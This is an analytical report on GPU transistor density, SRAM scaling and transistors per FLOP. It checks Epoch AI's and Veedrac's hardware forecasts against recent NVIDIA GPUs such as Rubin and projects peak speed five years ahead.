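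| TSMC process | Start of volume production | Cell area (µm²) | SRAM density (megabits per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (5 nm) | 2020 | 0.021 | about 32 |
| N3B (first 3 nm) | 2022 | 0.0199 | 33.6 |
| N3E (second 3 nm) | 2023 | 0.021 | about 32 |
| N2 (2 nm) | 2025 | 0.021 | 38.1 |

The 3 nm figures come from 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, and the 2 nm figures come from TSMC. Between N5 and N3E, the SRAM cell didn't shrink, while TSMC's stated logic density rose by about 1.6 times.

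The gain in SRAM density at 2 nm was probably closer to 10% than to 20%. TSMC states a density 1.1 times that of its previous process, and Semiconductor Packaging News' *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* gives a gain of 12%. Veedrac put the gain at just under 20%, which matches a rise from 31.8 to 38 megabits per mm², but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives 31.8 only as an approximate density for a 0.021 µm² cell.

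Since the cell is the same size, the gain came from the circuits around it. Cells in a column share a wire, with circuits for reading and writing at its end. If too many cells share a wire, they leak enough current to obscure the signal. LaPedus reports that the new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so TSMC could put 512 cells on each wire instead of 256 and use fewer supporting circuits. The cells now fill roughly four-fifths of the area, so removing all the remaining circuits would raise density by only about a quarter.

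### What larger caches do to the ratio

Suppose a designer has to add cache in proportion to compute, and each new process makes logic 1.6 times as dense but leaves SRAM unchanged. The compute that fits on a chip of fixed size then grows as follows:

| Memory's share of the area at the start | After one process generation | After two | After three | Memory's share after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
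| None | 1.60× | 2.56× | 4.10× | None |
| 10% | 1.51× | 2.21× | 3.13× | 31% |
| 30% | 1.36× | 1.74× | 2.12× | 64% |

A chip that starts with 30% memory gets barely half the compute that the logic shrinks alone would allow. Its transistors per FLOP still stay flat, because the numbers of logic and memory transistors both grow in proportion to compute. The memory limit instead slows the growth of overall transistor density, which Veedrac's ratio doesn't measure.

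Transistors per FLOP rise if on-chip memory (SRAM) has to grow faster than compute. A GPU multiplies large matrices in square blocks, and larger blocks reuse each number more times after loading it. If compute doubles and memory bandwidth stays the same, the blocks have to be twice as wide, so their running totals take up four times as much SRAM. If a fifth of the chip's transistors were originally in that SRAM, transistors per FLOP would rise by 20%.

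Memory limits are a small problem for matrix multiplication so far. Rubin needs blocks about 420 numbers wide to reach its 16-bit peak, and the running totals for one such block take up only 0.7 megabytes. The totals for a block large enough to reach its FP4 peak take up about 3.3 megabytes.

The SRAM area problem depends on how much of a GPU is memory. At N5's density, the 96-megabyte cache on the RTX 4090's chip would cover about 24 mm², or 4% of the die. Faster cells, control circuits, and the smaller memories inside each processing block would add to this. But if the total is closer to 10% than 30%, the problem will take several process generations to become severe.

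Designers can also free space on the main die by putting SRAM on a separate one. AMD has sold CPUs with extra cache stacked on top since 2022.

### Doing more with each byte

Batching is the most widely used way around the bandwidth limit. A company that runs a language model can generate text for many users at once, so the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 16-bit weights and short conversations, a batch of 208 users would bring Rubin up to its machine balance. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason high-throughput services batch so aggressively.

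Long conversations make batching less effective. To write the next token, the GPU also has to read stored numbers for every earlier token in the conversation, and users can't share these. In Llama 3.1 8B, they take up about 2.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 16,384 tokens. Rubin's memory can hold the model and about 126 such conversations. Reading all of this takes 15 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 67 tokens per second, and the GPU reaches only about 5% of its 16-bit peak.

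Model designers have reduced this memory use by having several parts of the attention step share the same stored numbers. Llama 3.1 8B stores a quarter as much as it would without sharing. Older models can need far more memory. *SPAD* (2025) estimates that eight H100s running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, have room for only about 66,000 tokens in total.

Shorter number formats reduce memory traffic as well as arithmetic. With 4-bit weights, Rubin could generate single-user text up to four times as fast as with 16-bit weights. These formats are already in use, but the benefit depends on the software. On the L4, where 4-bit weights should have given nearly a fourfold speedup, Chen measured speedups of 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times with three different software packages.

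Some researchers propose changing the hardware instead. *SPAD* suggests separate chips for reading prompts and writing text, so that neither has circuits it can't use. *Sangam* proposes putting arithmetic units next to the DRAM, but this design is still at the research stage.

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU already trades compute for bandwidth. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists it at 98 billion transistors, 500 megabytes of SRAM, 150 TB/s of bandwidth and 1.2 PFLOP/s in FP8. At six transistors per bit, the SRAM uses about a quarter of the transistors. Per transistor, the chip has less than a quarter of Rubin's FP8 speed but 27 times its bandwidth. It can reach its peak FP8 speed with only 8 FLOP per byte read from memory.

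The Groq chip is much worse than Rubin by Veedrac's measure, but it can generate text for a single user far faster if the model fits in SRAM. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill the SRAM of 2,000 of these chips, while four Rubin GPUs have enough DRAM to hold it.

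## Forecasts that extrapolate the ratio, and how they have fared

If we know the number of transistors per FLOP, we can turn a forecast of transistor counts into a forecast of GPU speed. In 2021, Veedrac forecast transistor density. In 2022, Epoch AI forecast peak GPU speed and the level at which it would stop rising. Neither forecast period has ended, but both forecasts can be partly checked against the GPUs of 2025 and 2026.

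### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI considered 21 features that might predict a GPU's peak FP32 speed, leaving out matrix units, and kept two. One was the number of cores and the other was the process size, meaning the length in a process's name, such as 7 nm. Fitting these to its 1,948 GPUs gave

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Under this formula, doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%. Core count and process size together explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed, and core count alone explains 94%.

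The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because peak FP32 speed is by definition two FLOP times the number of cores times the clock speed, so any formula that includes the number of cores should fit well. Process size probably improves the fit mainly because clock speeds tend to be higher on newer processes. Epoch AI's stated reason for including it was that more transistors fit on a chip when they are smaller, but the number of cores should already reflect that. Epoch AI did warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal, because process size and the number of cores are closely correlated.

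Epoch AI then extended the trends in both features. The average core count had grown by 29% a year, and process size had halved every 4.8 years. At these rates, the formula projected that speed would grow by 34% a year, with about four-fifths of that growth coming from cores. The projected speed of the fastest GPUs grew more slowly, doubling every 2.69 years.

Finally, Epoch AI set limits on how small transistors can get and how few a core can use. For transistor size, it collected published estimates ranging from about 0.5 nm, the spacing of atoms in silicon, to 3 nm for the length of a gate. It treated 0.7 nm as a hard lower bound and chose a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm. For transistors per core, it chose a distribution with a median of about 1.35 million, between the lowest value among all GPUs and the lowest among those used in leading AI experiments. That is 0.67 million transistors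 per FLOP per cycle, below Veedrac's one to two million.

A thousand simulations, each with randomly drawn limits and a randomly drawn trend in core counts, produced growth curves with two kinks. At the first, around 2030, transistors stop shrinking, and designers can then add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. At the second, around 2033, they can't reduce that number any further, and speed levels off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Across the simulations, GPUs reach this plateau between 2027 and 2035.

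The last few years of growth in this forecast therefore come entirely from a falling ratio. If core counts kept growing at their average rate, transistors per core would have to fall by about half from 2030 to 2033.

The height of the plateau also varies with the GPUs used for the forecast. When Epoch AI repeated the forecast for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the plateau rose to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, even though a physical limit should be the same in both cases. Epoch AI noticed this and put more trust in the result for the fastest GPUs, but the discrepancy suggests that the plateau depends a good deal on the slopes of the trend lines.

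Epoch AI also estimated a limit of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming three years of use, but appears not to have divided by the GPU's price. Three years is about 95 million seconds, so a GPU doing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would complete about 10²² FLOP in total. For a $10,000 GPU, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

### The plateau and the GPUs of 2025 and 2026

The formula can be checked by entering the core counts and process names of newer GPUs:

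| GPU | Year | FP32 cores | Process name | TFLOP/s by the formula | Rated TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2024 | 18,944 | 4 nm | 57 | 75 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 21,760 | 4 nm | 65 | 105 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 28,672 | 3 nm | 94 | 130 |

All three are 31 to 61% faster than the formula predicts, mainly because of their clock speeds. For the RTX 5090, the formula implies a clock of about 1.5 GHz, while NVIDIA rates the card at 2.41 GHz.

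The projection for the fastest GPUs has been more accurate. Starting from the RTX 3090's 35.6 TFLOP/s in September 2020, a doubling every 2.69 years gives 109 TFLOP/s by January 2025, when NVIDIA released the RTX 5090 at 105 TFLOP/s. The same rate gives 167 TFLOP/s by September 2026, while NVIDIA rates Rubin at 130 TFLOP/s. FP32 speed on NVIDIA's best GPUs has begun to fall behind the projection, years before the first kink.

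Both the RTX 5090 and Rubin exceed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the bottom of the predicted range is too low. The top of the range is 7.7 times Rubin's performance, and GPUs would reach it around 2034 at the projected rate.

By Epoch AI's formula, a GPU built on a 1.5 nm process needs about 280,000 cores to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 1.35 million transistors per core, that would take about 380 billion transistors, and NVIDIA's Rubin already has 336 billion. But NVIDIA used them to build 28,672 FP32 cores, at nearly 12 million transistors each, instead of the roughly 250,000 possible at 1.35 million. Epoch AI expected designers to move towards its lower limit once transistors stopped shrinking, but so far they have moved away from it.

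### Process names used as sizes

A process's name is a poor guide to the size of its transistors. Electronics For You's *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones* explains that "2 nm" names a generation and that such names stopped matching any single physical feature more than a decade ago. The average transistor on Rubin, a "3 nm" GPU, takes up a square almost 70 nm wide.

The nanometer figures in process names have also shrunk faster than the transistors. If a transistor's length and width had shrunk in proportion to those figures, going from 28 nm to 3 nm would have raised density 87-fold. Density rose only 16-fold between NVIDIA's K40 and Rubin, which use those two processes.

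Transistor density would have been a better input than process size, which Epoch AI knew was "a made-up term". It used process size because the names had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in past data, but two quantities that fell together for 15 years won't necessarily reach a limit together. A process name of 0.7 nm doesn't mark a physical limit, and density depends mostly on the spacing between gates and between wires, which is tens of times larger than that. The first kink could therefore come much later than 2030, or sooner if manufacturers run out of ways to reduce the spacing while the names keep shrinking.

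### What the forecast leaves out

Epoch AI stated that it had excluded matrix units, but the exclusion makes the plateau a poor guide to AI performance. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, four times the top of the predicted range, and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ in FP4. Matrix units may help even with FP32. Lockwood, whose website catalogues supercomputing hardware, lists Rubin at 400 TFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication, three times the rate of its ordinary cores. That figure probably relies on emulation on lower-precision units, as the GPU's FP64 matrix figure does.

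The omission matters for earlier predictions too. Epoch AI cites a 2022 Intel projection that chips would perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around 2030. The H100 came within 1% of that in 16-bit arithmetic that same year, but no NVIDIA GPU is close in FP32.

The forecast also leaves out 3D designs. If a manufacturer could stack two layers of cores and keep both running, the formula would give 89% more speed without shrinking the transistors. Heat might prevent that, and Epoch AI didn't model heat directly either.

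Epoch AI's argument is weaker for larger chips. It reasoned that even a tenfold increase in die size would raise speed only about threefold because of Pollack's rule, which holds that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area. But the rule applies to making a single CPU core more complex. A GPU designer with ten times the area can fit ten times as many cores, as Epoch AI notes in a footnote, and its formula then gives an 8.3-fold increase.

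### Veedrac's density forecast for 2028

Veedrac based his forecast on the logic circuit dimensions that the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projected for about 2028. He estimated that these implied about 10⁹ transistors per square millimetre in a single layer. NVIDIA's GPUs had around 5 × 10⁷ at the time, so what he called a "dumb extrapolation" gave a 20-fold increase.

Rubin has about 210 million transistors per mm². Even if its dies are as large as the reticle limit allows, as Lockwood's description suggests, the figure is 196 million.

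That is about four times the density Veedrac started from, and density would still have to grow about fivefold to reach 10⁹. GPUs have achieved slightly less than half of the required doublings in five of the seven years. Density would have to more than double every year to reach 10⁹ by the end of 2028. At the 21% a year that NVIDIA achieved between the A100 and Rubin, it would get there around 2034.

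The target was ambitious even by Veedrac's reading of history. A doubling every 2.5 years gives a sevenfold increase over seven years, not 20-fold. The target makes more sense for the densest chips of the time, such as Apple's M1 laptop processor.

His retrospective, however, puts the M1 at "227 transistors/mm²". Even if he meant 227 million, this looks wrong, because the M1's transistor count and area give 134 million. Apple's A14 phone chip, made on the same process, has 11.8 billion transistors on 88 mm² according to Tom's Hardware, which is also 134 million per mm². The error doesn't seem to affect his conclusion that the densest chips had improved by only about 35%, because Apple's 3 nm A17 has about 183 million transistors per mm², 36% more than the M1's correct figure.

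Going from 134 million to 10⁹ takes a 7.5-fold increase, less than the roughly ninefold increase the historical trend would have given between 2020 and 2028. The 20-fold forecast for GPUs therefore assumed that they would also catch up with phone and laptop chips. They have done so, since Rubin appears to be slightly denser than the A17. Most of the fourfold gain in GPU density since 2021 came from closing this gap, which NVIDIA can't do again.

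The newest process won't raise transistor density much. Veedrac wrote his retrospective before any 2 nm chips were on sale, and Apple announced the A20 Pro, one of the first 2 nm phone processors, on 9 September 2026. Wccftech lists a minimum density gain of 15% for TSMC's 2 nm process, which would raise Rubin's density to only about 240 million transistors per mm².

Veedrac also looked beyond 2028, to chips with many layers of logic. He imagined a 30 by 30 by 4 mm block with 100 layers, each with 10⁹ transistors per mm². It would have about 90 trillion transistors, nearly 270 times as many as Rubin. At Rubin's rated power per transistor, the block would give off around half a megawatt. Veedrac thought cooling channels inside the block could remove the heat, but this seems doubtful unless energy per operation falls very far. In his retrospective, he called the stacking forecast "still too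 speculative to judge".

### The roadmap's delay

The roadmap behind the 2028 forecast has since slipped. One of its main measures is half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring parallel wires. The edition Veedrac used in 2021 projected a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2028. By his 2025 retrospective, the roadmap had delayed this by five years, to 2033, with 7 nm following in 2034.

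The roadmap's explanation is that manufacturers have needed finer wires less than expected. They can add transistors by packaging several dies together or by moving the power wires to the back of the chip. Veedrac saw a parallel with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns and arrived many years late. Manufacturers kept postponing it because they could expose the same layer several times on older machines instead.

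He couldn't decide whether the delay meant that shrinking had hit a plateau or that engineers kept finding easier improvements. The distinction matters less for a density forecast, because easier improvements count only if they deliver the predicted density, and so far they haven't kept GPUs on course for 10⁹ by 2028. But easier improvements do affect how long growth can last, since a manufacturer that has postponed finer wires can still use them later.

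Veedrac had also argued in 2021 that hardware trends tend to stop suddenly when they meet a physical constraint. By 2025 he was less sure. DRAM had slowed abruptly but then kept improving at a steady, lower rate. If transistor density does the same, growth in GPU speed will slow rather than stop around the limits Epoch AI described.

### Grading the claim about performance

Veedrac gave no clear verdict on his claim that AI performance would rise with transistor counts, saying it was "lost in the noise" of much faster growth. Rubin shows why it is hard to tell what extra transistors contribute. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200, but Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists its FP4 speed as 3.5 times Blackwell's for training and 5 times for running models. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will train one large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

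The claim can be tested by holding the number format fixed. From the H100 to Rubin, transistor count rose 4.2-fold. Peak 16-bit speed rose nearly as much, but FP32 speed rose only 1.9-fold. Anyone who relied on Veedrac's argument in 2021 would have been roughly right about AI performance but would have overestimated the gains for scientific software that uses FP32.

### A five-year projection

The identity from the start of the report makes it easy to see how much each assumption matters. Suppose the area of silicon per GPU and the clock speed stay the same. Peak speed then grows with density and shrinks as transistors per FLOP rise:

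| Density growth per year | Transistors per FLOP | Peak speed after five years | 16-bit speed, starting from Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | Flat | 3.1× | 12 PFLOP/s |
| 1.25× | Up 5% a year | 2.4× | 10 PFLOP/s |
| 1.1× | Flat | 1.6× | 6 PFLOP/s |
| 1.1× | Up 5% a year | 1.3× | 5 PFLOP/s |

The higher density figure is close to what NVIDIA achieved between the V100 and Rubin. The lower one is closer to the recent gains TSMC states for chips with a mix of circuits. A 5% annual rise in the ratio is not especially pessimistic either. From the H100 to Rubin, transistors per 16-bit FLOP rose by 5 to 8% a year, although a faster clock offset most of that rise. In FP32, the ratio rose by about 11% a year from the P100 to Rubin.

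Slower growth in density would therefore reduce the projected speed more than a moderately worse ratio would. Slowing from 1.25× to 1.1× a year cuts the projected speed by nearly half, while the rising ratio cuts it by about a fifth.

All of these cases fall well short of the recent trend. If 16-bit speed kept growing by 62% a year, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, it would rise about 11-fold in five years, to 45 PFLOP/s. If density grew 1.25× a year and the ratio stayed flat, NVIDIA would need 3.7 times as much silicon per GPU to reach that speed, or seven to eight dies of today's size instead of two. If density grew 1.1× a year, it would need 14 dies. The alternative is another change as large as the introduction of matrix units, which nobody can predict by extrapolating the ratio.

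Even in the 3.1-fold case, a GPU would use between 3,100 and 5,500 W if 16-bit speed per watt keeps improving at the rate seen from the H100 to Rubin.

The forum commenter who attributed most past growth to density has also made a longer-term forecast, which assumes that nobody builds artificial general intelligence before 2045. The commenter expected density to grow by 1.1 to 1.2× a year and FLOP/s per unit of chip area by about 1.25×. Speed per dollar would grow faster, at about 1.4× a year, partly because competition would reduce NVIDIA's profit margin and cut the price of its chips to a quarter. Another commenter objected that NVIDIA's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. If so, removing the margin would give buyers only a third more compute for the same money.

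### Whether the ratio is worth extrapolating

A sceptic could reject all of these projections because the ratio divides every transistor on the chip by one kind of arithmetic, and so averages circuits that have little in common. If a designer doubled the transistor count and used the whole increase for matrix units, the FP32 ratio would double, even though each FP32 core would be as compact as before. NVIDIA did something close to this with the B200.

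The best defence of the ratio is that a GPU consists of repeated blocks, each with its own arithmetic, memory and control circuits. Adding blocks increases all of these together, so the average number of transistors per unit of compute can stay stable even though the circuits are very different. This works as long as the contents of a block stay roughly the same. When they change, using a separate ratio for each number format removes much of the problem. A single ratio for "GPU compute" would have hidden that, from the V100 to Rubin, transistors per FLOP fell by about a quarter in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and nearly tripled in FP32.

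Designers also choose the ratio and can change it, as NVIDIA did with the H100's extra cores and AMD did with Navi 10. Neither company has to repeat those decisions, but they aren't arbitrary. If a company adds cache or matrix units instead of cores, it presumably expects them to be worth more to its customers. A rising ratio may therefore accompany better downstream performance for the customers the company has in mind, but not necessarily for others, as FP64 users found with the B300.

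The hardest objection to answer is that the ratio may have stayed flat by coincidence. A 32-bit multiplier takes only about 20,000 transistors, while a GPU has millions for each FP32 core, so arithmetic alone would allow a much lower ratio. Perhaps designers happened to add cache, ray tracing and video hardware at about the same pace as they made everything else more compact. If so, the ratio could start to rise or fall at any time.

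On the other hand, Epoch AI's data covers 15 years, several manufacturers and many changes of design, and core counts and transistor counts still doubled at nearly the same rate. It would be surprising if the rates matched for that long by coincidence, and the repeated blocks are a plausible cause. But the data ends in 2021, and data-centre GPUs have since departed from the pattern in FP32, after AI customers wanted something other than FP32 cores. It seems reasonable to expect a stable ratio only for the arithmetic that most buyers are paying for.

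Even a flat ratio doesn't show whether Moore's Law will continue, and Veedrac didn't claim that it does. But if the ratio stays flat, a forecaster can concentrate on density, the amount of silicon per GPU and clock speed. Density may depend on money as well as physics. In the discussion of the long-range forecast, one participant argued that density has grown only because research spending has grown exponentially, and that density could grow more slowly if spending on AI chips levels off. The same person acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might pay for enough research to prevent this.

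*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) examines what could happen if density fails to keep up. Wentzlaff also co-wrote *The Accelerator Wall*. The new study models specialized chips on a set of benchmark tasks over the next eight process generations, from 3 nm to a process called A1.8. (The name stands for 1.8 ångströms, or 0.18 nm, which is less than the width of a silicon atom and far below Epoch AI's hard boundary.) It calculates that to keep delivering performance gains like those of the past with current design methods, chips would need at least 78 times as much area and cost at least 117 times as much to make.

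Spread over eight generations, that is about 1.7 times the area and 1.8 times the cost at each step. If the area of Rubin's main dies, 1,600 mm², grew by the same total factor, the GPU would have about 125,000 mm² of silicon, nearly the area of two wafers. The study covers specialized accelerators in general, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how the ratio could stay flat while GPUs reached prices few buyers could afford.

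Yu and Wentzlaff suggest making accelerators somewhat less specialized, so that several tasks can share the same circuits and a chip needs less area. Stacking dies would also fit more silicon into the same footprint, though it multiplies the heat given off per square millimetre. Their results are more optimistic than earlier predictions of dark silicon. They found that, for a limited number of layers, power density levels off and liquid cooling can keep all of the silicon running.
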